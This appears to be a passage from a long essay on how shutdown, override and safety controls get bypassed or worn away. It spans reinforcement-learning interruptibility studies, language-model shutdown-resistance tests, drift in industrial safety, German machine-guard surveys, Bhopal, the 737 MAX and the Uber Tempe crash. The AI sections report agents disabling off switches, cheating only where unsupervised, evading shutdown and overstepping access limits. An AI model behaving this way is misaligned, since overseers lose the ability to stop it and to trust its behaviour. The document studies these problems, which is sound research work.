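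They trained two algorithms for a million steps each. A2C, which learns from the results of its own current behaviour, as Sarsa does, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an elaborate version of Q-learning, was indifferent to the interruptions, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicts. But Rainbow was indifferent only after its programmers changed the code slightly so that it learned from the action the interruption imposed rather than the one it had proposed. Without that change, the algorithm loses the protection even though its formula is the same.

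Another of their boards tested a different control, supervision. A supervisor was present in half of all episodes, and the program could observe when. Taking a shortcut to the goal carried a penalty of 30, but only when the supervisor was present. Both algorithms learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was away. Safe interruptibility doesn't help here, because the program exploits the supervisor's absence and nobody is interrupting it.

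Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, found that the standard division between "on-policy" and "off-policy" algorithms does not predict which ones avoid interruptions, although these results seemed to fit it. On-policy algorithms such as Sarsa learn the value of the behaviour they are following, while off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning can learn about one way of behaving while following another. Langlois and Everitt split Sarsa into two versions, both on-policy. "Virtual" Sarsa updates its estimates with an action drawn from its own policy, and it ends up behaving like Q-learning and ignoring interruptions. "Empirical" Sarsa uses the action imposed on it and learns to avoid interruptions.

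They also tested evolution strategies, which try out many variants of a behaviour and favour those with the highest total reward. This method does not represent interruptions separately, and it will adopt any behaviour that raises the total. The port terminal's routing program is closest to this method, since it compares complete travel times and chooses the shortest.

Langlois and Everitt ran all four algorithms on a version of the warehouse board and on a board with a bottle of whisky. Drinking the whisky earns a small reward but makes most of the program's later moves random, which represents damage a machine might do to itself. In a third test, the program could do a task in a simulation or for real, and the real task earned a larger reward. A flaw in the reward let the program earn an extra point by cheating. If it chose the real task, a supervisor first simulated its behaviour and aborted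 the run if this showed the program cheating.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? | Behaviour under the supervisor's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Cheats in both settings, and the supervisor aborts the run (−3) |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Cheats in both settings, and the supervisor aborts the run (−3) |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Chooses the simulation, which nobody checks, and cheats there (1) |
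| Evolution strategies | Yes | No | Behaves honestly in the simulation and cheats in the real task (3) |

The supervisor's check gave the same results in all 100 training runs. Honest work on the real task would have scored 2. Langlois and Everitt argue that the two lowest-scoring algorithms are the best, because they cheat openly and so alert the supervisor to the flaw in the reward. Evolution strategies scored highest with a policy that looks honest whenever someone checks it, so an owner who chose an algorithm by score alone would have picked that one.

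The whisky column shows a drawback of ignoring interruptions. An algorithm that learns as if its chosen actions are always carried out does not learn to avoid whatever overrides them, whether that is a supervisor or a bottle of whisky. Designers can partly get round this by recording the whisky's effect as part of the world and a supervisor's stop as a change to the program's action. Q-learning will then avoid the whisky and still leave the off switch alone. At the terminal, the routing program's data record stops as part of the world, as longer trips, so replacing its algorithm with Q-learning would not help unless somebody also changed how the stops are recorded.

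### When one machine learns from another's interruptions

A method that makes a single learner safe to interrupt may fail when several learners share the same space. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes control to brake, while Bob, in the car behind, never intervenes. Each car earns reward for arriving quickly and loses some for driving too close to the car ahead.

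Adam's braking slows both cars, but he does not dare to brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car therefore does better by following too closely, despite the small penalty. Adam's brake pedal still works, but he is afraid to use it even when there is snow on the road and he needs to slow down. According to El Mhamdi and colleagues, giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm designed for a single learner would not solve this.

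They propose a stricter requirement called dynamic safe interruptibility. The machines must keep exploring every action despite interruptions, and the way each experience changes a machine's estimates must not depend on how likely interruptions are. Machines can meet this requirement with an algorithm such as Q-learning if they observe everyone's actions, but not if they observe only their own, even in very simple games. In that case, the other machines' interrupted behaviour affects their rewards and they cannot identify the cause. If they receive a signal whenever an interruption happens, they can discard those experiences and meet the requirement. Adam's car would therefore have to signal to Bob's car whenever Adam takes over. These are theorems about small formal models, and they assume that each machine can fully observe the state of the whole system, which cars in traffic cannot do.

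### Training without a preference about run length

Recent work on shutdown changes the reward instead of the update rule. The indifference training that Thorstad criticises uses a reward function called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories), which lowers the machine's reward each time it chooses a run length it has chosen before.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, a machine plays a game twice and can't remember the first round during the second. In each round it can choose a short game or a long one. Playing well scores 1 at either length, except that the second game scores only 0.9 if it is the same length as the first. A machine that always chooses the long game scores 1.9 in total. One that chooses at random repeats the same length half the time and scores 1.95 on average. The best policy is therefore to choose the length at random and play well at either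 length.

Thornley et al., in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, trained simple programs this way in gridworlds, and the programs learned both halves of that policy. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to larger reinforcement learning programs and to language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text. With two standard training algorithms, the reinforcement learning programs pursued their goals 11 and 18 per cent more effectively than programs trained with a conventional reward.

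*Towards Shutdownable Agents* then tested the language models in an unfamiliar situation, where a model could give something up to influence when it would be shut down. According to the paper's online summary, the average probability of doing so fell after training from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. Before training, influencing the shutdown was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts for both models, but afterwards it was the most likely choice on 1 per cent of prompts for Qwen and almost none for Llama.

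The training looks more successful on one measure than on the other. After it, a model that always takes its most likely option would almost never interfere. But language models often pick options at random in proportion to their probabilities, and the Qwen model would then still give something up to influence its shutdown about 3 times in 10. A machine with no preference about how long it runs should never give anything up to change that, so the training has only partly worked in situations it didn't cover.

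### Language models asked to stop

In September 2026, Knecht and colleagues reported tests of 17 language models working as agents, meaning that they could use software tools and carry out tasks in several steps. An agent interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3 per cent of multi-agent runs, compared with 8.4 per cent of control runs, according to the Financial Express. Explicitly telling agents not to interfere made the behaviour less common but did not end it. The newspaper adds that the tests took place in controlled environments and do not establish that today's systems would resist a real shutdown or could defeat a well-designed one.

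In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is evidence that agents can cross limits on what they may access, but not that they avoid being stopped.

The effect of an explicit instruction matters because such results have a rival explanation. A model usually has several instructions at once, such as to finish a task and to allow a shutdown, and it may misjudge which has priority. This dispute began when Schlatter et al. (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, gave models a series of questions and told them partway through that asking for the next question would run a script that switched them off. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later questions.

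Some models often interfered with shutdown, even when explicitly told not to. But the models differed greatly, and small changes in wording affected the results. Oddly, models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited*, a short replication project, credits researchers at Google DeepMind with the rival explanation that the behaviour came from ambiguous instructions, not self-preservation. Their analysis, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, reports that Google's Gemini model often wrote in its reasoning that the setup might be a trick, or that the real puzzle might be to deal with the shutdown notice and still finish the maths. The researchers still consider the behaviour a legitimate concern, because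 developers cannot be sure that their instructions cover every situation an agent will meet. Thorstad accepts that some leading systems may resist shutdown in some situations, but thinks most of the results for twelve of the models Schlatter and colleagues tested could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a way to check a digital signature on a stop request, because an agent might otherwise not know whether the request came from its operator or an outsider. They took records of partly finished software tasks, inserted the request at one of ten points, and noted whether the agent stopped. They ran 63,000 tests, covering every combination of seven models, 150 tasks, six versions of the request and the ten points.

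Overall, the agents failed to stop in 0.8 per cent of tests on bug-fixing tasks, 1.4 per cent on recorded conversations with developers, and 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. An industrial emergency stop that failed once in 70 presses would be unacceptable, but these rates are far below those from the staged multi-agent tests. Biyani and colleagues had also run tests before they added the signature check. In some of these, they planted a false stop request, which the agent ought to ignore, in the data it was reading.

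| Terminal-Bench results | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Obeyed a false request, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

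A test that counts only failures to stop would give a good score to a model that obeys anyone. When Fable 5 could not check who was asking, it ignored almost a quarter of genuine requests to stop, but also 31 of the 32 false ones. With the check, it stopped for every genuine request. Without the check, Gemini ignored fewer genuine requests than Fable 5, but it also stopped for most of the false ones.

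In the conversations with developers, 61 per cent of the failures came after the agent had checked the signature and learned that the request was genuine, so uncertainty about who was asking does not explain every failure. In 18.5 per cent of the failures in these conversations, the agent agreed to stop but selected the option for postponing, which may have been a clerical error. In about a quarter, the agent's stated reason was that the task came first. A separate AI model sorted the agents' explanations into categories, and Biyani and colleagues caution that these do not establish what caused the behaviour.

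The wording of the request also affected how often the agents stopped. One version warned the agent that it had used 95 per cent of its budget and told it to stop at once. In one of these tests, Kimi K3 treated the order as a deadline, replying that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. The agents complied most often when the message said that the task had been cancelled and nobody would use their changes, which left them no unfinished work to protect.

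## Do companies wear down safety functions when they press for output?

A factory manager, unlike the port terminal's routing program, knows what an emergency stop is for and may face prosecution if someone gets hurt. Jens Rasmussen, who had spent decades studying industrial risk at a Danish research laboratory, argued in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) that this knowledge is often not enough to protect safety functions from cost-cutting. He concluded that safety can decline in a company where nobody wants less of it.

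### Three boundaries

Rasmussen pictures work as a point that moves in a space with three boundaries. They mark where the company loses too much money to survive, where the staff have more work than they can accept, and where the work is no longer safe and an accident may follow.

Rules and targets leave people some freedom in how they do a job, so methods vary from day to day. Rasmussen compares this variation to the random jostling of molecules in a gas. Two pressures give the variation a direction. Managers push for lower costs, which moves the work away from economic failure. Workers look for ways to save effort, which moves it away from overload. Both pressures tend to move the work towards the third boundary.

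Suppose a crew cleans a mixing machine every evening. The instructions require them to lock off the power first, which takes ten minutes. One evening they are short of time and skip this step. Nobody touches the start button, and they go home early. By trying small variations and keeping the quicker ones, the crew can end up working less safely without planning to, much as the evolution strategies in the gridworld experiments kept whatever raised the total reward.

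Safety researchers describe an efficiency-thoroughness trade-off in such cases. Time spent checking cannot be spent on production, and people have to decide how much checking is enough before they know whether anything is wrong.

Rasmussen considers many of these departures from the rules reasonable. People who write instructions usually think about one task at a time, while workers have several to finish. Civil servants can even strike by following their rules to the letter. After an accident, investigators can therefore easily find someone who broke a rule, although people may have broken the same rule many times without an accident.

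Safety campaigns counteract the pressure for output, but Rasmussen thinks they work only while the company keeps them up. People may also use up an extra safety margin. He cites research that found drivers with anti-lock brakes changed their behaviour in ways that offset the benefit.

### How layers of protection wear away

Designers of hazardous plants rely on defence in depth, meaning several separate protections against the same accident. Rasmussen argues that when cost pressure dominates, these defences are likely to "degenerate systematically through time", because losing one has no immediate, visible effect.

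Suppose a chemical plant has three protections, each run by a different department. Each protection independently fails 1 in every 100 times it is needed. A disturbance occurs ten times a year and leads to disaster only if all three fail.

| Protections in service | Chance that a disturbance leads to disaster | Average time between disasters |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100,000 years |
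| Two | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 years |
| One | 1 in 100 | 10 years |
| None | Certain | About 5 weeks |

A department that wants to save money might calculate that the plant could manage without that department's protection, because with the other two working, disasters would still be 1,000 years apart on average. But if two departments reason this way and both drop their protections, the interval falls to 10 years, even though neither made an arithmetical mistake. Rasmussen argues that the safe limit for one person depends on what people in other departments have already done, which that person often cannot see.

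Companies are slow to learn of this error from experience. A plant with one protection left has a 90 per cent chance of getting through a year without a disaster (0.99 to the tenth power), and a 37 per cent chance of getting through ten years, but the savings appear in every year's accounts. These invented figures also understate the risk because they treat failures as independent, when a single round of budget cuts could weaken all three protections at once.

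Rasmussen concludes that if the defences against an accident have weakened, an ordinary slip can set it off, and preventing that particular slip will probably only delay the accident until another slip occurs.

In *Why we need new accident models*, Dekker calls this slow movement towards the limits of safe operation "drift into failure" and emphasises how small the steps are. A company extends a maintenance interval slightly, nothing goes wrong, and the longer interval becomes the starting point for the next extension. On one type of airliner, the interval between greasings of a vital screw in the tail grew from about 300 flight hours to about 2,550 before a crash in 2000.

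This kind of drift also undermines incident reporting. Mechanics report departures from normal practice, but once a longer interval is in the schedule, following it is normal practice, so they don't report it. Dekker therefore doubts that collecting more incident reports will make very safe industries much safer.

Companies can lose redundancy in the same way they lose other protections. Modern management methods have helped hospitals reduce idle capacity, but that capacity used to absorb surges in demand. Without it, a small delay in one department can stop work in a distant one.

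### What would count against the model

Researchers have since turned Rasmussen's sketch into a computer simulation, which reproduced the drift he described under various conditions. This shows that his assumptions are enough to produce drift, but not that they hold in real companies.

His evidence from industry has a different weakness. He cites court reports on several disasters, including the 1974 explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, and the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident. Investigators search disaster sites for worn defences far more thoroughly than anyone searches a plant that has never had a disaster. The court reports would be the same even if drift were the exception and most plants under the same pressure kept their defences in good order.

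The model can also be made to fit either outcome. If defences decline, one can say that cost pressure was stronger, and if they hold, that the safety campaign was stronger. A fair test would measure cost pressure and safety effort in advance at a group of similar plants, then track their losses of safety functions. If the plants under heavier cost pressure lost no more safety functions than the others, and had made no greater effort to protect them, the result would count against Rasmussen's model.

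*When technology awakens willingness but stalls action* reports survey evidence that low to moderate performance pressure went with better safety behaviour in the firms studied, possibly because it made people feel more accountable. The benefit faded above estimated turning points of 3.47 and 3.86 on a five-point scale, and the average firm was below both. This counts against a rule that more pressure always means less safety, but it doesn't rule out drift in firms under severe pressure.

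Measuring drift as it happens is difficult too. *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen* (Krasnovsky, 2026) notes that many useful measurements of software services are shares of a whole. If engineers spend a smaller share of their week on testing, they may be neglecting it, or they may be testing as much as before and working longer hours on something else. The services also change so often that a monitoring model can be out of date before the rare failure it was meant to predict occurs.

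### Bypassed guards in German factories

German accident insurers have twice studied how often people bypass the safety devices on factory machines. For the first study, *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006), Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues sent a questionnaire to about 1,000 people, most of them safety experts, and used a longer one to examine about 200 machines. The 940 people in the final sample estimated that just under 37 per cent of protective devices were permanently or temporarily out of action, according to the full DGUV report.

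That figure is an average of estimates. DGUV's questionnaire asked for percentages "in your opinion", and nobody counted the devices. The figure's meaning also changed as it spread. A DGUV press release gives it as at least 37 per cent of machines, whereas KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), from a German newsletter on safety standards, applies it to protective devices. If one of a machine's four guards is taped open, the whole machine counts towards a share of machines, but only one of its four devices counts towards a share of devices.

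The detailed part of the study can't supply a rate either. Inspectors filled in the longer questionnaire only when they found a bypassed device or someone pointed one out, so all 202 machines had one. These cases are more useful for explaining how and why people bypass devices:

- The job took an average of about 12 minutes, and in about three-quarters of cases nobody had to make or buy a special tool or key.
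- When people had bypassed a device for a particular task, such as setting up the machine, they left it bypassed for automatic running in 69 per cent of cases.
- On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), operators rated the resulting danger at 2.5 on average, while inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.2.

Apfeld and colleagues attribute the operators' low ratings to experience. Someone who works every day at a machine with a bypassed guard and sees nothing go wrong comes to think it is harmless. Like the supervisor's stops at the terminal, the guard helps too rarely for one operator to notice the benefit.

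Both of Rasmussen's pressures appear in the reasons people gave. In the general questionnaire, 43 per cent of the reasons concerned time or output: 22 per cent were working faster, 14 per cent pressure of time or performance, and 7 per cent higher production. Convenience was also among the most common answers. But of the machines whose safety devices people had bypassed for automatic running or for setting up, some 30 to 40 per cent offered no safe way to do the job with the device working, so the designer had left the operator little choice.

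The second survey, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, collected answers from 839 people between 2020 and 2022. Respondents estimated that safeguards were bypassed on 27.2 per cent of machines, permanently on 10 per cent and only for certain tasks on 17.2 per cent. The permanent cases are particularly dangerous because people who don't know about the bypass may use the machine. Respondents most often named fault clearance as a task that leads to bypassing (63.3 per cent), followed by setting up (52.1 per cent) and repairs (51.1 per cent). In all three, workers often need to see or move parts that a guard hides or stops.

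The fall from 37 to 27.2 per cent does not show that bypassing became less common, because the first figure covers devices in metalworking and the second covers machines in all sectors. In the second survey, the figure for wood and metalworking firms alone was 39.6 per cent of machines. But 57.3 per cent of respondents thought that bypassing had declined over the previous ten years, while 18.5 per cent thought it had increased and the rest saw no change. The respondents may not be typical, since most were safety professionals, whose job is to prevent bypassing, and they had chosen to answer an appeal made at trade fairs and seminars, in journals and on social media.

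If the reported decline is real, drift is not inevitable. Since 2006, laws and standards have put more pressure on manufacturers and factory owners to remove the reasons for bypassing safety functions.

### What managers knew

Of the respondents, 50.7 per cent reported a case in which a superior knew about a bypass, and only 16.9 per cent could rule this out. DGUV treats such knowledge as tolerance and compares the two groups of companies.

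| Respondents' answers | Managers tolerated bypassing | Managers did not |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with bypassed safeguards | 33% | 22.9% |
| Machines with permanently bypassed safeguards | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| Accident rate | 36.8% | 17.9% |

DGUV concludes that managers have a huge influence on bypassing. That is plausible, since workers who see a manager walk past a taped-down safety switch learn that output comes first. But causation could also run the other way, because managers are more likely to find out about bypassing where there is more of it. The accident figures are ambiguous for a similar reason, since DGUV asked whether bypassing had ever caused an accident, and an accident is one way for a manager to find out about it.

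Company size probably explains little of the gap of about 10 percentage points between tolerant and other companies. Respondents in firms with fewer than 50 employees put the share of machines with bypassed safeguards at 37.1 per cent, against 23.1 per cent in large firms, and more of them reported that a manager knew (59.1 against 45 per cent). But a rough calculation from these figures, leaving out medium-sized firms, suggests that size alone would produce a gap of only about 1 point. Other differences, such as older machines or tighter deadlines, might explain more.

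A tolerated bypass is still erosion if the manager never asked what injury the guard prevents.

### Guards and emergency stops

The German figures are about people bypassing guards, which gives them more control over a machine but less protection from it. DGUV asked about fixed guards, movable guards and devices such as light barriers, which stop a machine when someone interrupts the light beam. It did not ask about emergency stops, so its results can't show whether companies remove them.

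The survey responses offer some support for the idea that people bypass controls that get in their way. Among the respondents, 45.4 per cent reported that people bypassed movable guards frequently or permanently, compared with 32.1 per cent for fixed guards and 14.9 per cent for devices such as light barriers. DGUV attributes the lower figure for light barriers and similar devices to workers generally finding them less of a hindrance, although differences in how easy the devices are to defeat could also contribute.

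By that logic, people have little reason to bypass an emergency stop they seldom press. The supervisor's stops at the terminal are frequent, so they are more like a movable guard, which people have more reason to bypass.

### Bhopal

Rasmussen's list of disasters also includes Bhopal, in India. On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid, at a pesticide plant there. The plant belonged to Union Carbide India, a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. A violent reaction heated the tank, and the escaping gas killed thousands of people. Rasmussen argues that cost pressure had moved the organisation towards an accident, and he rejects the idea that unrelated failures happened to coincide.

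At least three of the plant's protections were not ready for use that night:

| Protection | Purpose | Condition | Connection with cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Keep the liquid cold, so that any reaction would be slower | Shut down months earlier | Running it used power and coolant |
| Gas scrubber | Neutralise escaping gas with caustic soda | On standby | Unclear, as the unit was not producing the chemical at the time |
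| Flare tower | Burn off escaping gas | Disconnected, awaiting new pipework | A delayed repair, which may or may not have been meant to save money |

The plant was losing money, and its managers had also cut staff. Shutting down the refrigeration is the clearest case of a cost cut that removed a protection. The state of the scrubber and the flare fits Rasmussen's account, but a plant without money troubles may also have equipment on standby or under repair.

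Union Carbide maintains that the accident began when a disgruntled employee deliberately put water into the tank, and it rejects the explanation that water leaked in while workers were washing out pipes. Rasmussen's view is that the source of the water matters less than the state of the defences, because a plant needs protection against more than one possible cause.

Union Carbide also says that the designers had not planned for a reaction with so much water, and that the safety systems could not have contained it. If so, a working scrubber and flare might have made little difference to the number of deaths, and the main fault lay in the original design rather than in the later erosion of safety functions. The argument is weaker for the refrigeration, because a colder tank would have heated up more slowly and given the operators more time to respond.

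## What happened to overrides and backups in transport accidents?

Investigators could establish which protections were out of service at Bhopal, but not how much each would have helped. Aircraft, trains and test cars record their own speed and controls continuously, so after a crash investigators can often work out what a missing control would have done. Four questions help to compare such cases:

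- What were people trying to improve?
- Which control did they lose or weaken?
- Who decided on the change, and for what reasons?
- Would the control have changed the outcome?

The last question matters because a company can carelessly drop a backup and then have an accident that the backup could not have prevented. These cases, like the disasters on Rasmussen's list, cannot show how often companies drop controls.

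### An automatic system that overpowered the pilots

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX from the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. On both flights, a faulty sensor caused an automatic system called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose down repeatedly.

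A 737's pilots raise and lower the nose with the control column, which moves the elevators, two hinged surfaces on the tail. Holding the column against a steady force is tiring, so the pilots also trim the aircraft, which means adjusting the stabiliser, the larger surface that carries the elevators, until the nose stays where they want it without pressure on the column. They can trim with thumb switches that run an electric motor, or by turning a wheel by hand. Automatic systems use the same motor. If the stabiliser moves too far in the wrong direction, pulling back on the column won't be enough to counter it.

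Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than the previous model, the 737 NG, and mounted them higher and farther forward. According to the FAA's preliminary review of the aircraft's redesign (2020), the new engines made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow in some unusual situations, such as near a stall. MCAS corrected this by moving the stabiliser nose-down, which made the column feel heavier to a pilot pulling it back. The MAX would not have met the rules without MCAS or something comparable. Boeing therefore added it to comply with the rules rather than to save money, although the need for it came from engines chosen to save fuel.

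The original design could go wrong in four steps:

1. A sensor falsely reported a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on only one.
2. MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down by up to 2.5 degrees, at 0.27 degrees per second. The full movement took about 9 seconds.
3. A pilot pressed the thumb switch, which stopped the movement and reversed it.
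4. When the pilot released the switch, MCAS reset itself. Five seconds later it moved the stabiliser nose-down again.

Each MCAS command moved the stabiliser by a set amount, regardless of its current position. If MCAS moved it 2 degrees each time and the pilot moved it back by only 1.5, it would be 2 degrees out of position after four rounds. The FAA found that repeated commands put the stabiliser so far out of position that the crews could not counter it with the elevators alone. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one.

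### What the pilots could still do

Boeing had kept the pilots' means of stopping MCAS. Either pilot could interrupt it with the thumb switches, and the crew could disable it with two "cutout" switches that disconnected the trim motor.

A Lion Air crew did this on the same aircraft the day before the crash. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the other two what to do. They flew on safely to Jakarta. The captain wrote several of the warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the cutout switches, so the next crew did not know that the switches had solved the problem.

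The FAA concluded from this flight that an average crew with no prior knowledge could identify the fault and deal with it. But this flight had three pilots in the cockpit, so it is weak evidence of what two can do. The third pilot provided redundancy that nobody had planned and that the next flight lacked.

On 7 November 2018, the FAA ordered crews to follow a revised procedure for a stabiliser that moves when it should not. The Ethiopian crash happened four months later, so a working override and a published instruction to use it were not enough to prevent it.

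### Two changes from the earlier model

Pilots had more ways to stop automatic trim on the 737 NG than on the MAX.

| Pilot's action | 737 NG | 737 MAX as first approved |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the cutout switch for automatic trim | Stops automatic trim but leaves the thumb switches working | No such switch: either one stops all electric trim |
| Use both cutout switches | Stops all electric trim | Stops all electric trim |
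| Pull the column back against automatic nose-down trim | Stops the trim | Does not stop MCAS |

The column was changed because MCAS was meant to work while a pilot was pulling back, for example in a tight turn, so pulling back could no longer switch it off. But pilots also naturally pull back when the nose drops unexpectedly, and both crews did so. A column that stopped MCAS would probably have prevented the worst of the nose-down trim, but it would also have made MCAS useless for its purpose.

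Boeing defended the cutout switches by saying that its procedure for a runaway stabiliser had always required pilots to use both. Crews who followed the procedure would have lost the use of the thumb switches on either model. This is a good defence if the crew follows the checklist and can then trim by hand.

The Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches but could not turn the trim wheel, because the aircraft was flying so fast that the air pressed too hard on the tail. The flight data suggest that they then restored the electric power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. With the older switches, they could in principle have kept MCAS off and used the motor to raise the nose, but only by departing from the checklist during an emergency. The older switches would therefore have given them a better chance but not a reliable escape. In later tests, the FAA found the force needed to turn the wheel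 acceptable up to the aircraft's maximum operating speed, which the Ethiopian flight had exceeded.

### How far pilot training explains the design

Airlines save money if pilots who already fly one model can move to the next without time in a flight simulator. The House Committee's staff found that Boeing made avoiding simulator training a design objective for the MAX. Boeing aimed for what the FAA calls Level B training, which pilots can complete on a computer. It had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of about $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training.

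This objective influenced what Boeing told people about MCAS. In an internal note from 2013, staff warned that describing MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and training, and they planned to present it as part of an existing trim system. Boeing later got the FAA to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. As a result, the pilots on the Lion Air flight did not know MCAS existed, although they had a working override for it.

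Training costs explain the physical changes much less well. The column stopped working against MCAS because of what MCAS was designed to do. Changing the cutout switches made the MAX less like the earlier model, which a company trying to minimise the differences had some reason to avoid. The wish to avoid training may still have had an indirect effect, since a simulator session on MCAS failures might have revealed how hard they were to handle.

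The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blames the crashes on several causes, including faulty technical assumptions, Boeing's lack of openness and poor oversight by the FAA. Its staff worked for the majority party, but they had an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. Maintenance also contributed to the Lion Air crash, because a repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement sensor and nobody caught the error before the flight.

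One warning on the MAX was lost through a software error unrelated to cost-cutting. The aircraft was supposed to alert pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the error meant that the alert worked only if the airline had chosen an optional gauge. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, judged that it did not affect safety, and chose to leave the correction to a later software update. That decision was based on a poor estimate of the alert's value.

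### A limit on what MCAS may do

Boeing's redesign kept MCAS and restricted it in three main ways:

- MCAS compares both sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees.
- It can make only one nose-down command each time the angle of attack becomes high, and using the thumb switches no longer resets it.
- It must stop moving the stabiliser while the elevators still have enough movement left for the pilots to control the nose with the column alone.

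The last restriction is a hard constraint, like one the port terminal's owner could place on the routing program. MCAS can still make the column heavier, but it can't take away the pilots' ability to overrule it. This restores much of the control pilots lost when the column no longer stopped MCAS, while still letting MCAS work in a tight turn.

The FAA also required the aircraft to remain safe after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, without relying on the crew to complete an emergency procedure quickly. Boeing met this requirement by having the two flight control computers monitor each other and shut down erroneous trim commands. It also made the alert for disagreeing sensors standard on every aircraft and revised eight emergency procedures. The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020.

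### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own automated driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over when necessary. Her override worked throughout, and she could take control immediately by steering, braking, accelerating or pressing a red knob.

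The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It reconstructs the last seconds before the collision from the car's data and cameras.

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down towards her phone |
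| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency but holds back braking, with no alert | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
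| 0.02 | Disengages | Takes the steering wheel |

The car was travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) just before it hit her, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The system had more than five seconds' warning but could not use it. Whenever it changed its classification of an object, it discarded the object's previous positions, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as something new. Its designers had also not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The NTSB regarded errors like these as normal in a system under development, so it concentrated on the backups.

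### The emergency brakes that Uber switched off

Volvo had fitted the car with a system that could detect pedestrians and cyclists, warn the driver of a collision ahead, and brake if the driver did not respond. It worked when a person was driving, but Uber had arranged for it to switch off whenever the automated driving system was on.

Uber and Volvo gave two technical reasons for turning off Volvo's emergency braking. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each might misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritise commands if both systems sent them. Uber had addressed both problems when it resumed testing nine months later. It had changed the frequency of its own radars and worked with Volvo on rules for which system took priority, and Volvo's emergency braking stayed on.

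Volvo simulated how its system would have responded, using 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. Even if the driver did nothing, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of the 20 versions, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

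Volvo had an interest in this result, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The result also looks slightly optimistic, because the NTSB's figures show that the system could slow the car by at most 28 mph to protect a pedestrian, which would leave about 16 mph from a starting speed of 44 mph. But Thatcham Research, an independent British vehicle-testing organisation, got a similar result when it recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

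The NTSB concluded that Uber had "removed a layer of safety redundancy" by switching off Volvo's system without replacing all of its capabilities. Of the controls missing that night, Volvo's system has the strongest evidence that it would have saved the pedestrian or made her injuries less severe.

### A second's delay

Uber's own system could brake, but only under restrictions. If an emergency required hard braking, the system first waited one second, a delay Uber called action suppression. During this second it checked whether the danger was real and looked for a way around it, while the operator had a chance to take over. If the danger remained, the system braked firmly only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, without trying to minimise the force of the impact.

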